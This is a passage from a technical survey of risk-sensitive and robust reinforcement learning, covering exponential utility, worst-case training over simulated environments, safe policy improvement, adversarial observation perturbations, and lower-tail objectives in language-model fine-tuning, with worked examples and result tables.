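$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse, because $e^{\beta R}$ is then largest for the lowest returns. A positive $\beta$ makes it risk-seeking.

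For small $|\beta|$, we can expand the exponential as $1 + \beta R + \tfrac12\beta^2R^2$. Taking the logarithm of its average and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$U_\beta \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}(R)$$

With a slightly negative $\beta$, this is the objective of APO with a probability factor of $|\beta|/2$.

For large $|\beta|$, the lowest return dominates the average. If the minimum return has probability $p$, then for negative $\beta$

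$$\min R \;\le\; U_\beta \;\le\; \min R + \frac{\log(1/p)}{|\beta|}$$

so the utility approaches the minimum as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity. How fast it does so depends on $p$. In the one-in-a-million example, the first action still has a utility of 99.8 at $\beta = -0.1$ and 12.8 at $\beta = -1$. It ranks below the action that always pays 0 only when $|\beta|$ exceeds about 13.8.

The table applies the formula to two policies from the first section. Policy A returns −50 in 10% of episodes and 10 in the rest. Policy C returns 3 or 13 with equal probability.

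| $\beta$ | A, utility | A, mean–variance approximation | C, utility | C, mean–variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| −0.1 | −27.2 | −12.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| −1 | −47.7 | −158 | 3.7 | −4.5 |

Policy B always returns 3, so its utility is 3 at every $\beta$. A's utility falls below B's once $|\beta|$ exceeds about 0.0056. C's utility stays above B's at every $\beta$, because raising any return raises the utility. Exponential utility therefore avoids the main fault of a variance penalty, which can rank C last because its unexpectedly high returns increase the variance. However, both methods depend on the reward scale.

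Exponential utility also gives a lower probability bound. The probability that $e^{\beta R}$ reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level, which implies that for negative $\beta$

$$\Pr\Big(R \ge U_\beta - \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{|\beta|}\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

For A at $\beta = -1$ and 98 percent confidence, this bound is −51.6, close to the true minimum of −50. The mean minus seven standard deviations gave −122 at the same confidence. The exponential bound loosens to −66.3 at $\beta = -0.1$. For any fixed $\beta$ and $\delta$, the subtracted term is the same for every policy, so an update that raises the utility raises the bound by the same amount.

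### The policy gradient and its noise

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which weights each episode's actions by the return. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, study a version for exponential utility. They drop the logarithm, which doesn't change which policy is best, and apply the derivation from the first section with $e^{\beta R}/\beta$ in place of $R$:

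$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta R}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

With a negative $\beta$, every episode's weight is negative, so the update discourages the actions in all episodes, but far more strongly in those with low returns. Unlike the CVaR gradient, this gradient doesn't vanish when the worst episodes all have the same return, because episodes with higher returns have different weights.

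At $\beta = -0.1$, one of A's failures has 403 times the weight of a success. In a batch of 20 episodes with two failures, the failures have 98 percent of the total weight. About 12 percent of such batches contain no failure, and the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ is then 0.37 instead of the true 15.2. As $|\beta|$ grows, the variance of one sample divided by the squared mean approaches $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the worst return. Exponential utility uses every episode, but when rare failures dominate it, the number of episodes needed for a good estimate is still proportional to $1/p$.

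The noise can be worse when episodes have no fixed length. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022) consider a system that runs indefinitely and split its history into cycles at each return to a particular state. They show that the squared error of an exponential estimate can have an infinite mean even if the estimate starts at the correct value. For example, suppose a cycle continues with probability 0.5 at each step and every extra step multiplies its weight by 1.5. Each extra step then multiplies the contribution of longer cycles to the mean weight by $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, so the mean is finite, but it multiplies their contribution to the mean squared weight by $0.5 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$, so the variance is infinite.

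Moharrami and colleagues cap the weight at a limit $M$. This makes the variance finite but biases the estimate, so they raise $M$ slowly during learning and prove that the estimate then converges to the true utility. They also apply a smooth version of the cap to the policy gradient.

### Earlier rewards do not cancel

The algorithm that Noorani and colleagues run weights each action by $e^{\beta R_t}$, where $R_t$ includes only the rewards from step $t$ onwards. They justify dropping earlier rewards by arguing that they are independent of the later action's gradient. Earlier rewards do drop out when the objective is the mean return, because they only add a constant, but in exponential utility they multiply the weight, and they also affect which state the agent is in.

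Suppose $\beta = -1$ and a coin flip first gives a reward of −10 or 0. The policy treats the two resulting states alike and either pulls a lever or does nothing. Pulling adds 1 after the −10 and subtracts 2 after the 0, so the possible returns change from −10 and 0 to −9 and −2, and the utility rises from −9.3 to −8.3. With the earlier reward removed, pulling gives 1 or −2 and doing nothing gives 0, so the update discourages pulling even though it is the better action. The algorithm therefore doesn't generally follow the gradient of the stated objective.

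### Does risk aversion speed up learning?

Noorani and colleagues tested the algorithm on Cart-Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards. They trained for 2,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds and then changed the pole's length. On Cart-Pole, risk-sensitive REINFORCE learned faster than ordinary REINFORCE at both $\beta = -0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At the original pole length, neither the mean return nor CVaR differed significantly between the final policies. When the length changed, the risk-sensitive policies maintained their performance over a wider range of lengths than the ordinary ones, especially with the negative $\beta$.

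On Acrobot, ordinary REINFORCE failed to learn unless the researchers subtracted a baseline from the returns. The risk-sensitive versions did about as well as REINFORCE with a baseline, or slightly better. Noorani and colleagues also built a risk-sensitive actor-critic version. On Cart-Pole, its risk-neutral counterpart needed 5,000 episodes to perform about as well as the risk-sensitive versions did after 2,000.

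These results support the claim of faster learning on two small tasks, but caution is unlikely to be the reason, since the risk-seeking setting helped too. Noorani and colleagues point to the expansion

$$\frac{e^{\beta R_t}}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta} + R_t + \frac{\beta R_t^2}{2} + \dots$$

and describe everything except $R_t$ as a built-in baseline. Only the constant $1/\beta$ is a true baseline. The other terms depend on the action and so change the objective.

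How the update weights actions may also explain the results for negative $\beta$. Cart-Pole gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls. At $\beta = -0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the exponential weight is 0.38 for an action with ten steps left and 0.02 for one with fifty left. The update therefore gives the most weight to the last actions before the fall, which probably caused it.

One setting in the actor-critic tests was $\beta = -0.001$. Discounted returns on Cart-Pole lie between 0 and 100, so the exponential utility at this $\beta$ is at most 1.25 below the mean. A gap this small can hardly explain a large difference in learning speed, so the form of the update is a more likely cause.

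### An exponential cost of exploration

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and measure regret in exponential utility. They prove that in the hardest environments, after enough episodes, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

$$\frac{e^{|\beta|H/2}-1}{|\beta|}\sqrt{T\log T}$$

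where $T$ is the total number of time steps. The utility itself always lies between 0 and $H$, so the exponential factor is not a result of the units.

For negative $\beta$, the proof uses two actions that usually return $H$ but sometimes return 0. The worse action fails with probability $e^{-|\beta|H}$, so its failures contribute about as much to $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ as its successes. With $H = 100$ and $\beta = -0.1$, it fails about 45 times in a million. An action that failed half as often would have a utility about 2.9 higher but a mean return only 0.002 higher, so the difference matters to an agent that maximises this utility but is negligible to a risk-neutral one. Telling these failure rates apart takes roughly half a million trials of each action.

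Fei and colleagues also give two algorithms whose regret eventually grows more slowly than the number of episodes, one of them a form of Q-learning. Both add an exploration bonus that grows with $|\beta|$, so a more cautious objective requires more exploration. Fei and colleagues call the algorithms nearly optimal, but the upper bounds on regret contain $e^{3|\beta|H^2}$, while the lower bound contains $e^{|\beta|H/2}$. In the example above, these are $e^{3000}$ and $e^5$. The upper bounds therefore give almost no information about a realistic training run.

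Both findings can hold because they measure different things. Noorani and colleagues count how many episodes a policy needs to perform well on tasks where failure is common early on and every fall provides information. Fei and colleagues measure the loss from not yet knowing which action is best when the answer depends on very rare events. An update rule can use each batch efficiently, but the batch provides no information about failures it doesn't contain.

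The exponential factor in the lower bound also grows with $|\beta|H$. Compared with its value near $\beta = 0$, it is about 29 times as large when $|\beta|H = 10$, but only 3 percent larger when $|\beta|H = 0.1$. The actor-critic test at $\beta = -0.001$ matches the second case if the maximum discounted return of 100 is used in place of $H$, so the theorem is no reason to expect slow learning in that test.

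Proofs about policy gradients often count the updates needed to make the gradient small, but reaching a small gradient in fewer updates doesn't necessarily mean reaching a good policy sooner. At $\beta = -0.1$, an episode that returns 100 has a weight of only about 0.0005 after division by $|\beta|$, so the gradient can be tiny even if a much better policy exists.

### Discounting changes the problem

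With exponential utility and no discounting, unlike with CVaR, the agent can choose its best action without knowing the total reward it has already collected. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards multiply the score of every option by the same factor.

Discounting complicates this. A reward $t$ steps ahead shrinks by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\gamma^t$. The best policy for the whole return may therefore be cautious at first and nearly risk-neutral later, even in the same state. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, avoid this by using a recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975, which keeps $\beta$ fixed at every step:

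$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta \max_{a'}Q(s',a')}\Big]$$

This nested utility can differ a lot from the utility of the whole return. Suppose the only reward comes after 20 steps and is 0 or 100 with equal probability, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = -0.1$. Discounted to the start, the reward of 100 becomes 12.2, so the mean return is 6.1. The utility of the whole return is 4.3, but the nested utility is only 0.8, because the recursion applies the full $\beta$ to the undiscounted reward and discounts afterwards.

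Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for a negative $\beta$ and any policy that uses the same rule at every step, the nested utility is never higher than the utility of the whole return, so the nested utility also gives a lower probability bound when combined with the inequality above. Solving the recursion finds the policy with the highest nested utility, but another policy may have a higher utility for the whole return. For non-negative rewards and episodes that are certain to end, the gap between the two optimal values shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

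Thoppe and colleagues also give two Q-learning algorithms. Because the average sits inside a logarithm, using a single observed next state gives a biased estimate. The first algorithm tracks the inner average separately and updates it faster than $Q$. The second learns an exponential of $Q$, which removes the logarithm. They prove that both converge with probability 1 when the agent learns from a continuous stream of experience, but they give convergence rates only for the first algorithm with independent samples and for a single-number version of the second.

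In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 percent chance of moving the agent to a state where the reward is −10 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the mean return of always taking the risky action is 0.92, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. At $\beta = -0.1$, the risky action has a nested utility of −47.6, compared with 0 for the safe one.

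### A tail-sensitive actor-critic

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use the same nested criterion in an actor-critic algorithm. They prove that each application of the recursion shrinks any error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so each policy has exactly one nested value. They also prove that the critic's parameters converge if the regularisation is strong enough, but they converge to the solution of an approximation, which can differ from the nested utility.

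The approximation replaces the troublesome logarithm with a formula that uses a learned model of the next state. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that if the model matches the true transitions, the critic simply learns a mean value with an altered reward. In the critic's units, that reward is $\beta r - \gamma \mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next state. Dividing by $\beta$ to return to ordinary units gives

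$$r - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,\mathcal{H}$$

When $\beta$ is negative, the second term is a bonus. At $\beta = -0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds 69 when a fair coin flip decides the next state. In this limit, the supposedly cautious setting therefore favours unpredictable transitions, and the supposedly risk-seeking setting penalises them.

On CliffWalking, where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, the final routes averaged 17.0 steps at $\beta = -0.01$, 15.5 at $\beta = 0$ and 15.0 at $\beta = 0.01$, over five seeds. The cautious agent, with negative $\beta$, stayed farthest from the edge. Route length varied most at the negative $\beta$ and not at all at the positive one. A bonus for entropy, which comes only from the policy's random actions because the environment is deterministic, could explain this difference. But an agent that collected the full bonus would have little reason to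 finish, so the effect during training was probably much weaker than the formula implies. A Q-learning method for exponential utility also produced longer routes at the negative $\beta$, with 20.5 steps compared with 15.5 at the positive one.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the agent saw only the patient's current blood glucose. The version with $\beta = -0.01$ kept glucose stable in the adult patient shown, while a risk-neutral baseline drove it to a fatal low. A competent risk-neutral controller should also keep the patient alive, so part of this difference is probably because the baseline had learned badly.

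In the stock-trading test, the agents trained on prices from 2013 to 2019, and the researchers used 2020 to choose $\beta$ and 2021 to 2023 for the final evaluation. The table also includes a method that learns the whole return distribution and maximises CVaR. Drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak. It can exceed 100 percent here because the agents could borrow and the calculation doesn't compound losses.

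| Method | Total return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = -0.1$ | +46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| $\beta = -0.05$ | +24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
| $\beta = -0.01$ (chosen on 2020 data) | +22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| $\beta = 0$ | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| Distributional, CVaR | +47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

The CVaR method beat the chosen version of the new algorithm on all three measures. Jonnalagadda and colleagues reply that their method is simpler and that $\beta$ gives smooth control over risk. The table doesn't support smooth control, because the largest drawdown falls and then rises as $\beta$ becomes more negative, while the total return keeps rising. Two rows also show a gain alongside a negative Sharpe ratio. A series of returns with a negative average can't compound to a gain, so either the columns average the five training runs in different ways or one of them contains an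 error.

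## Worst cases across uncertain or altered environments

All the objectives so far concern a policy's returns in one environment. A robot that returns 10 in every episode on a dry floor satisfies $\Pr(R \ge 10) = 1$ there, but the same policy may fall every time on a wet floor and return −50. Episodes on the dry floor contain no information about the wet one, so the problem can't be found by collecting more of them or by choosing a more cautious $k$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Cautious policies do sometimes cope better with altered environments. For example, Noorani and colleagues' risk-sensitive policies coped with a wider range of pole lengths. But a guarantee for a second environment requires an assumption about how it relates to the first.

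A small change in the environment can break a policy. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used TRPO to train three policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and then tested each policy at other masses. Even slightly different masses made the robot fall when it tried to move forward, and none of the policies worked at every mass.

### Training on the worst simulated models

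EPOpt, the algorithm of Rajeswaran and colleagues, replaces the single simulator with a distribution over simulators that represents the designer's beliefs about the real robot. For each update, it draws 240 simulators with different masses, friction, joint damping and inertia, and runs one episode in each. It then takes a TRPO step using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns.

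EPOpt's stated objective is the average return in the worst share of models, but the algorithm ranks individual episodes. Suppose half the models return 0 or 10 with equal probability and the other half always return 4. The first group averages 5, so the worst half of the models are those that always return 4. The worst half of the episodes average only 2, because they include every 0. EPOpt therefore selects episodes that went badly by chance as well as episodes from bad models, though this matters little if returns within each model hardly vary.

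EPOpt also only approximates the CVaR gradient. The CVaR gradient subtracts the quantile, whereas EPOpt subtracts a prediction fitted to the worst episodes, so it reinforces the better episodes among them. Using a small $\varepsilon$ from the start made learning unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues trained on all episodes for the first 100 of 200 updates.

The table shows the returns of the hopping robot on a grid of test models.

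| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Many models, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Many models, worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Many models, worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Many models, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Many models, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the gain in mean return came from training on many models. Keeping only the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5 percent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Keeping only the worst twentieth lowered the mean by 10 percent and barely improved the 5th percentile.

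The result depends on the chosen distribution of training models. When every model had a mass of 6 and only the other parameters varied, the policy still handled a broad range of masses, though narrower than when mass varied too. If the distribution is badly wrong, EPOpt can use data from the target environment to correct it, giving more weight to models that fit the observed movements. In a test where the initial distribution was far from the true mass and friction, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 target episodes, while training TRPO from scratch would have taken more than 20,000.

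### A lower bound for the worst environment

Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization (MRPO) tries to raise the mean return in the worst environment without neglecting the others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, derive a lower bound for this purpose. Let $J(\pi, p)$ be the mean return of policy $\pi$ in environment $p$, and let $w$ be the environment where the current policy does worst. For a new policy $\pi'$ and any distribution $P$ over environments,

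$$J(\pi', w) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[J(\pi', p)\big] - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[\epsilon(w, p)\big] - c\,d(\pi, \pi')$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $c$ is a constant and $d$ measures how much the policy changes. $\epsilon(w,p)$ measures how much the next-state probabilities differ between the two environments, from 0 to 1. The two sides are equal if $P$ puts all its weight on $w$ and the policy stays the same. Maximising the right-hand side over $\pi'$ and $P$ therefore cannot lower the mean return in $w$, as with TRPO's bound.

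An update that improves a policy's return in the worst environment can still lower the worst-case return. Suppose the policy's mean returns in two environments are 5 and 6, and an update changes them to 7 and 4. The first environment's mean has risen, but the lowest mean has fallen from 5 to 4. Jiang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the worst environment's mean return is similar from one update to the next, which they justify by the small size of each update.

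The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 19,800, while returns lie between −100 and 100. An average $\epsilon$ of just over 0.01 therefore makes the bound useless. In a deterministic simulator, $\epsilon$ is 1 if a change in mass always even slightly alters the next state.

The practical algorithm therefore replaces this penalty with a tuned constant $\kappa$ times the difference in parameters such as friction. It runs one episode in each of 100 random environments and keeps an environment for training if

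$$\text{return in } p \;-\; \kappa \times \text{distance from } w \;\ge\; \text{return in } w$$

This keeps the worst environment, others close to it, and distant ones where the policy does well. In the experiments, Jiang and colleagues used the worst 10 percent of environments instead of the single worst. They compared MRPO with training on all the random environments and with their own version of EPOpt, which trained only on the worst 10 percent. Each cell gives the average return and then the average of the worst 10 percent, over four random seeds.

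| Task | All environments | Worst 10% only | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopping robot | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 | 929 / 351 |
| Double pendulum | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 | 9,185 / 5,137 |
| Cart-Pole | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 | 999 / 988 |

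MRPO lowered the average return by 10 percent on the walker and 15 percent on the half-cheetah, but raised returns in the worst environments by about the same percentages. It didn't lower the average return on the other four tasks. Training only on the worst environments often lowered even the worst returns, because the policy never became competent. Jiang and colleagues don't mention the warm-up that Rajeswaran and colleagues found necessary, so the table may understate how well EPOpt can perform.

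MRPO also did best at friction levels below the training range, although every method got worse as friction fell. Kim and Sreenath (2026) write in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that policies often fail when the dynamics differ from training, and that existing robust methods can be unstable or too conservative.

### How the size of the set controls caution

A robust Markov decision process needs no probabilities for the different environments. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible dynamics, and the agent maximises the mean return under the worst of them:

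$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[R]$$

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use a common type of set. For each state and action, it contains every distribution over next states whose absolute differences from the estimated probabilities sum to at most $e$.

The policies from the first section show the effect of $e$. Policy A returns −50 with an estimated probability of 0.1 and 10 otherwise. The largest shift that $e$ allows moves a probability of $e/2$ from the good outcome to the bad one, so A's worst-case mean is $4 - 30e$. Policy C returns 3 or 13, and its worst-case mean is $8 - 5e$ until that reaches 3. Policy B always returns 3.

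| $e$ | A's highest failure rate | A's worst-case mean | C's worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 11% | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 60% | −26 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 100% | −50 | 3 |

With $e = 0$ the agent maximises the ordinary mean, and with a large enough $e$ it maximises the minimum return. It prefers A to B only when $e$ is below 1/30. If the set instead allows each outcome's probability to grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, the worst-case mean of a single random outcome is exactly its CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.2$, A's failure rate can rise to 0.5, which gives a mean of −20, matching the CVaR in the first section.

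In a longer task, this type of set usually lets the worst dynamics vary independently across states and actions. That makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but the set can then include impossible combinations, such as a robot that is heavy in one position and light in the next. EPOpt avoids this because each of its models has the same mass throughout the episode.

The usual way to enforce a cost limit is to turn it into a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that this can miss the best permitted policy when the limit must hold for every environment in the set. In its grid-world test, a method that ignored model uncertainty could exceed the limit under the worst dynamics.

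### Pessimism when data are limited

*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) mentions a standard statistical bound that can be used to set the size of the set from data. With two possible outcomes and 95 percent confidence, the bound gives $e \approx 2.7/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials. If A's observed failure rate were exactly 10 percent, the agent would need about 6,600 trials before $e$ was small enough for it to choose A over B.

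Until then, the agent can keep its current policy. Chow and colleagues accept a new policy only if its worst-case mean exceeds the current policy's mean, which they assume is known. Their simplest method avoids the robust problem by subtracting $\gamma R_{\max}\,e/(1-\gamma)$ from each reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This is quick to compute but very cautious. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.02$, it subtracts almost the entire range of possible rewards. The robust method takes more computation, but its guaranteed mean for any policy is at least as high.

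If the current policy's mean return is also uncertain, a common test compares the new policy's worst case with the current policy's best case. Petrik and colleagues point out that the current policy can fail this test even against itself, so they compare both policies under the same dynamics. In their example, the current policy has a mean return of 2 under one set of possible dynamics and 1 under another. One alternative gives 3 and 1, and a second gives 2 and 2. Each improves on the current policy under only one set of dynamics, but choosing between them by a coin flip guarantees an improvement of 0.5 under both. Finding such policies is NP-hard in general, so their practical algorithm treats the current policy's own dynamics as known exactly.

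Pessimism helps even when no guarantee is needed. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that overestimating a policy's return does more harm than underestimating it. Underestimating most policies does little harm if the estimate for at least one good policy is about right, but a single large overestimate can lead the agent to choose a bad policy.

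Suppose the data come from a good policy with a mean return of 2, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. A thousand untried policies each have a mean return of 0, and their estimates have standard errors of 1. The highest of those estimates will be about 3.2, so an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will almost always choose a bad one. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate gives the good policy about 1.8 and the highest-scoring bad one about 1.2, so the agent will usually choose correctly. Buckman and colleagues make the amount of pessimism adjustable, and their theory suggests that the best amount is generally between none and the maximum. Their guarantees, like those of Petrik and Chow, concern the mean return.

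### A guaranteed mean is not a guaranteed episode

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use old data to test whether a new policy's mean return reaches a chosen level. Their method uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find a promising policy and the rest to test it once. If the policy fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. They keep the test data separate because a bad policy would eventually pass by luck if they tried many policies on the same data.

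The recorded episodes come from other policies, so the test multiplies each return by how many times more likely the new policy was to take the same actions. These weights can be extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten actions, the weight is 1,024. The safest version of the test caps the weighted returns, which can only lower their mean, and makes no assumption about their distribution. On a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, this version needed 900 episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with a method that reduces overfitting. A less strict version based on resampling the data needed as few as 50 episodes across the tasks tested. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases on the hill task and never on the other two, although the limit was 5 percent.

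Like TRPO's inequality, this is a bound on the mean return, but its 95 percent confidence refers to the sampling of the data. At most 5 percent of datasets would lead the algorithm to approve a policy whose mean return is too low. In a lower probability bound, 95 percent is instead the share of episodes whose return reaches the bound.

A policy can pass a test of its mean return and fail a requirement on individual episodes, or the reverse. Suppose the required mean is 3 and the tester has 4,000 episodes from policy A itself. A's true mean is 4, so it passes a standard test at 95 percent confidence about 97 percent of the time. But a tenth of its episodes return −50, so it fails a requirement that 95 percent of episodes return at least 3. Policy B meets that requirement because it returns 3 in every episode, but if A is the current policy, B fails the test for improvement because its mean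 is lower than A's. More data would make the estimates of both means more precise but would not prevent A's −50 returns.

Thomas and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same. If customers' behaviour changes after a company has collected its advertising data, the guarantee is only approximate.

### When an adversary alters the observations

The agent's observations can also become unreliable while the environment stays the same, for example because someone has tampered with a sensor. The standard defence trains the policy against the strongest possible adversary, which alters each observation within a small limit to make the mean return as low as possible. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied why this defence reduces ordinary return so much.

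If an altered observation never changes which action is best, a policy that always takes the best action is optimal both with and without attacks, so in principle the two goals don't conflict. Without this assumption, an attack could make two states that require different actions look the same, and no policy could do best in both.

Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the training process. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the objective wherever the policy is fragile, which creates valleys between good policies. Gradient-based training can't cross these valleys and stops at a policy that resists attacks but earns little. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended up at such a poor solution. The example shows that these solutions exist, but the evidence that they explain the results for large neural networks is indirect.

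Their method, BARPO, uses a different adversary during training. This adversary looks for the altered observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, measured by KL divergence, whether or not this lowers the return. BARPO also adds the ordinary PPO objective. Each cell in the table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under any of six attacks.

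| Task | PPO | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced ordinary return by 32 to 72 percent compared with PPO. BARPO's ordinary return was 4 percent lower than PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7 percent lower on Ant, but higher on the other two tasks. Under the worst attack, BARPO outperformed three earlier defences on every task, though by only 4 percent on Hopper. It took about twice as long to train as PPO.

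When BARPO was trained without the ordinary PPO objective, its return under no attack was only about 3,600 on both HalfCheetah and Ant. Adding that objective to training against the strongest adversary recovered the no-attack return on these tasks, but the return under the worst attack was still less than half of BARPO's. Much of BARPO's resistance to attacks therefore seems to come from its milder adversary.

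The "worst" return here is the average over 50 episodes under the most damaging attack, so it doesn't measure the worst episodes. On HalfCheetah, BARPO averaged 3,181 with a standard deviation of 1,593, so some attacked episodes returned far less than the average.

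## Lower-tail objectives in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models that have already learned to predict text. The model answers a prompt, a scorer rates the answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is an episode, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The return is the score of the finished answer, normally without discounting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers. For mathematics and code, the scorer is often a checker, a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

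Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so for a given prompt the whole spread of returns comes from the model's own sampling. A model that always gave its highest-scoring answer would maximise the mean, the CVaR and the minimum return all at once. But developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to keep its text fluent and varied. With $r$ for the score and $\tau$ for the weight of the penalty, training then maximises the mean of

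$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The policy with the highest mean $G$ still gives low-scoring answers some probability, so making them rarer has a cost.

### Bad answers and bad prompts

A language model's lower tail can mean two things. Suppose a harmful answer scores −50 and any other answer scores 10. For every prompt, model X gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time. Model Y always gives a harmful answer to 10 percent of prompts and never to the rest. Both have a mean score of 4, like policy A in the first section, but their CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ depends on how we group the answers.

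| Measure at $\alpha = 0.1$ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | −50 | 4 |
| CVaR of all answers together | −50 | −50 |
| Mean score on the worst tenth of prompts | 4 | −50 |

A method that improves the first measure makes the model more consistent on each prompt, but the model can still answer a class of prompts harmfully every time. That matters if users can find and repeat those prompts.

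### Averaging the worst answers to each prompt

In 2024, Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), which applies CVaR to language-model training. RA-RLHF ranks sampled answers by reward and updates the model on the lowest-ranked ones (Liu, Wu and colleagues, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). Each training run covers only one risk level, so a developer who wants several has to train and store several models.

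Liu and colleagues train one model for all of them. The algorithm draws a risk level $\alpha$ for each prompt, gives both to the model, and maximises the CVaR of $G$ for that prompt. A small extra network predicts a threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. Apart from a correction for the penalty, an answer's weight in the update comes from the earlier formula that expresses CVaR through the average shortfall:

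$$u = \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta - G,\, 0)$$

All answers above the threshold have the same weight, as with return capping. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a threshold of $\eta = 4$, an answer with $G = 9$ has a weight of 4 and one with $G = 2$ has a weight of −6. The best threshold is the VaR, as in that formula. Unlike the standard CVaR gradient, this update also uses answers above the threshold.

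The risk level $\alpha$ determines how the model's weights are adjusted. Training keeps the original weights fixed and learns five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. A small network converts $\alpha$ into the proportions for mixing the five sets. This adds about 1 percent more parameters to a model with 70 million. Writing the desired risk level into the prompt worked less well.

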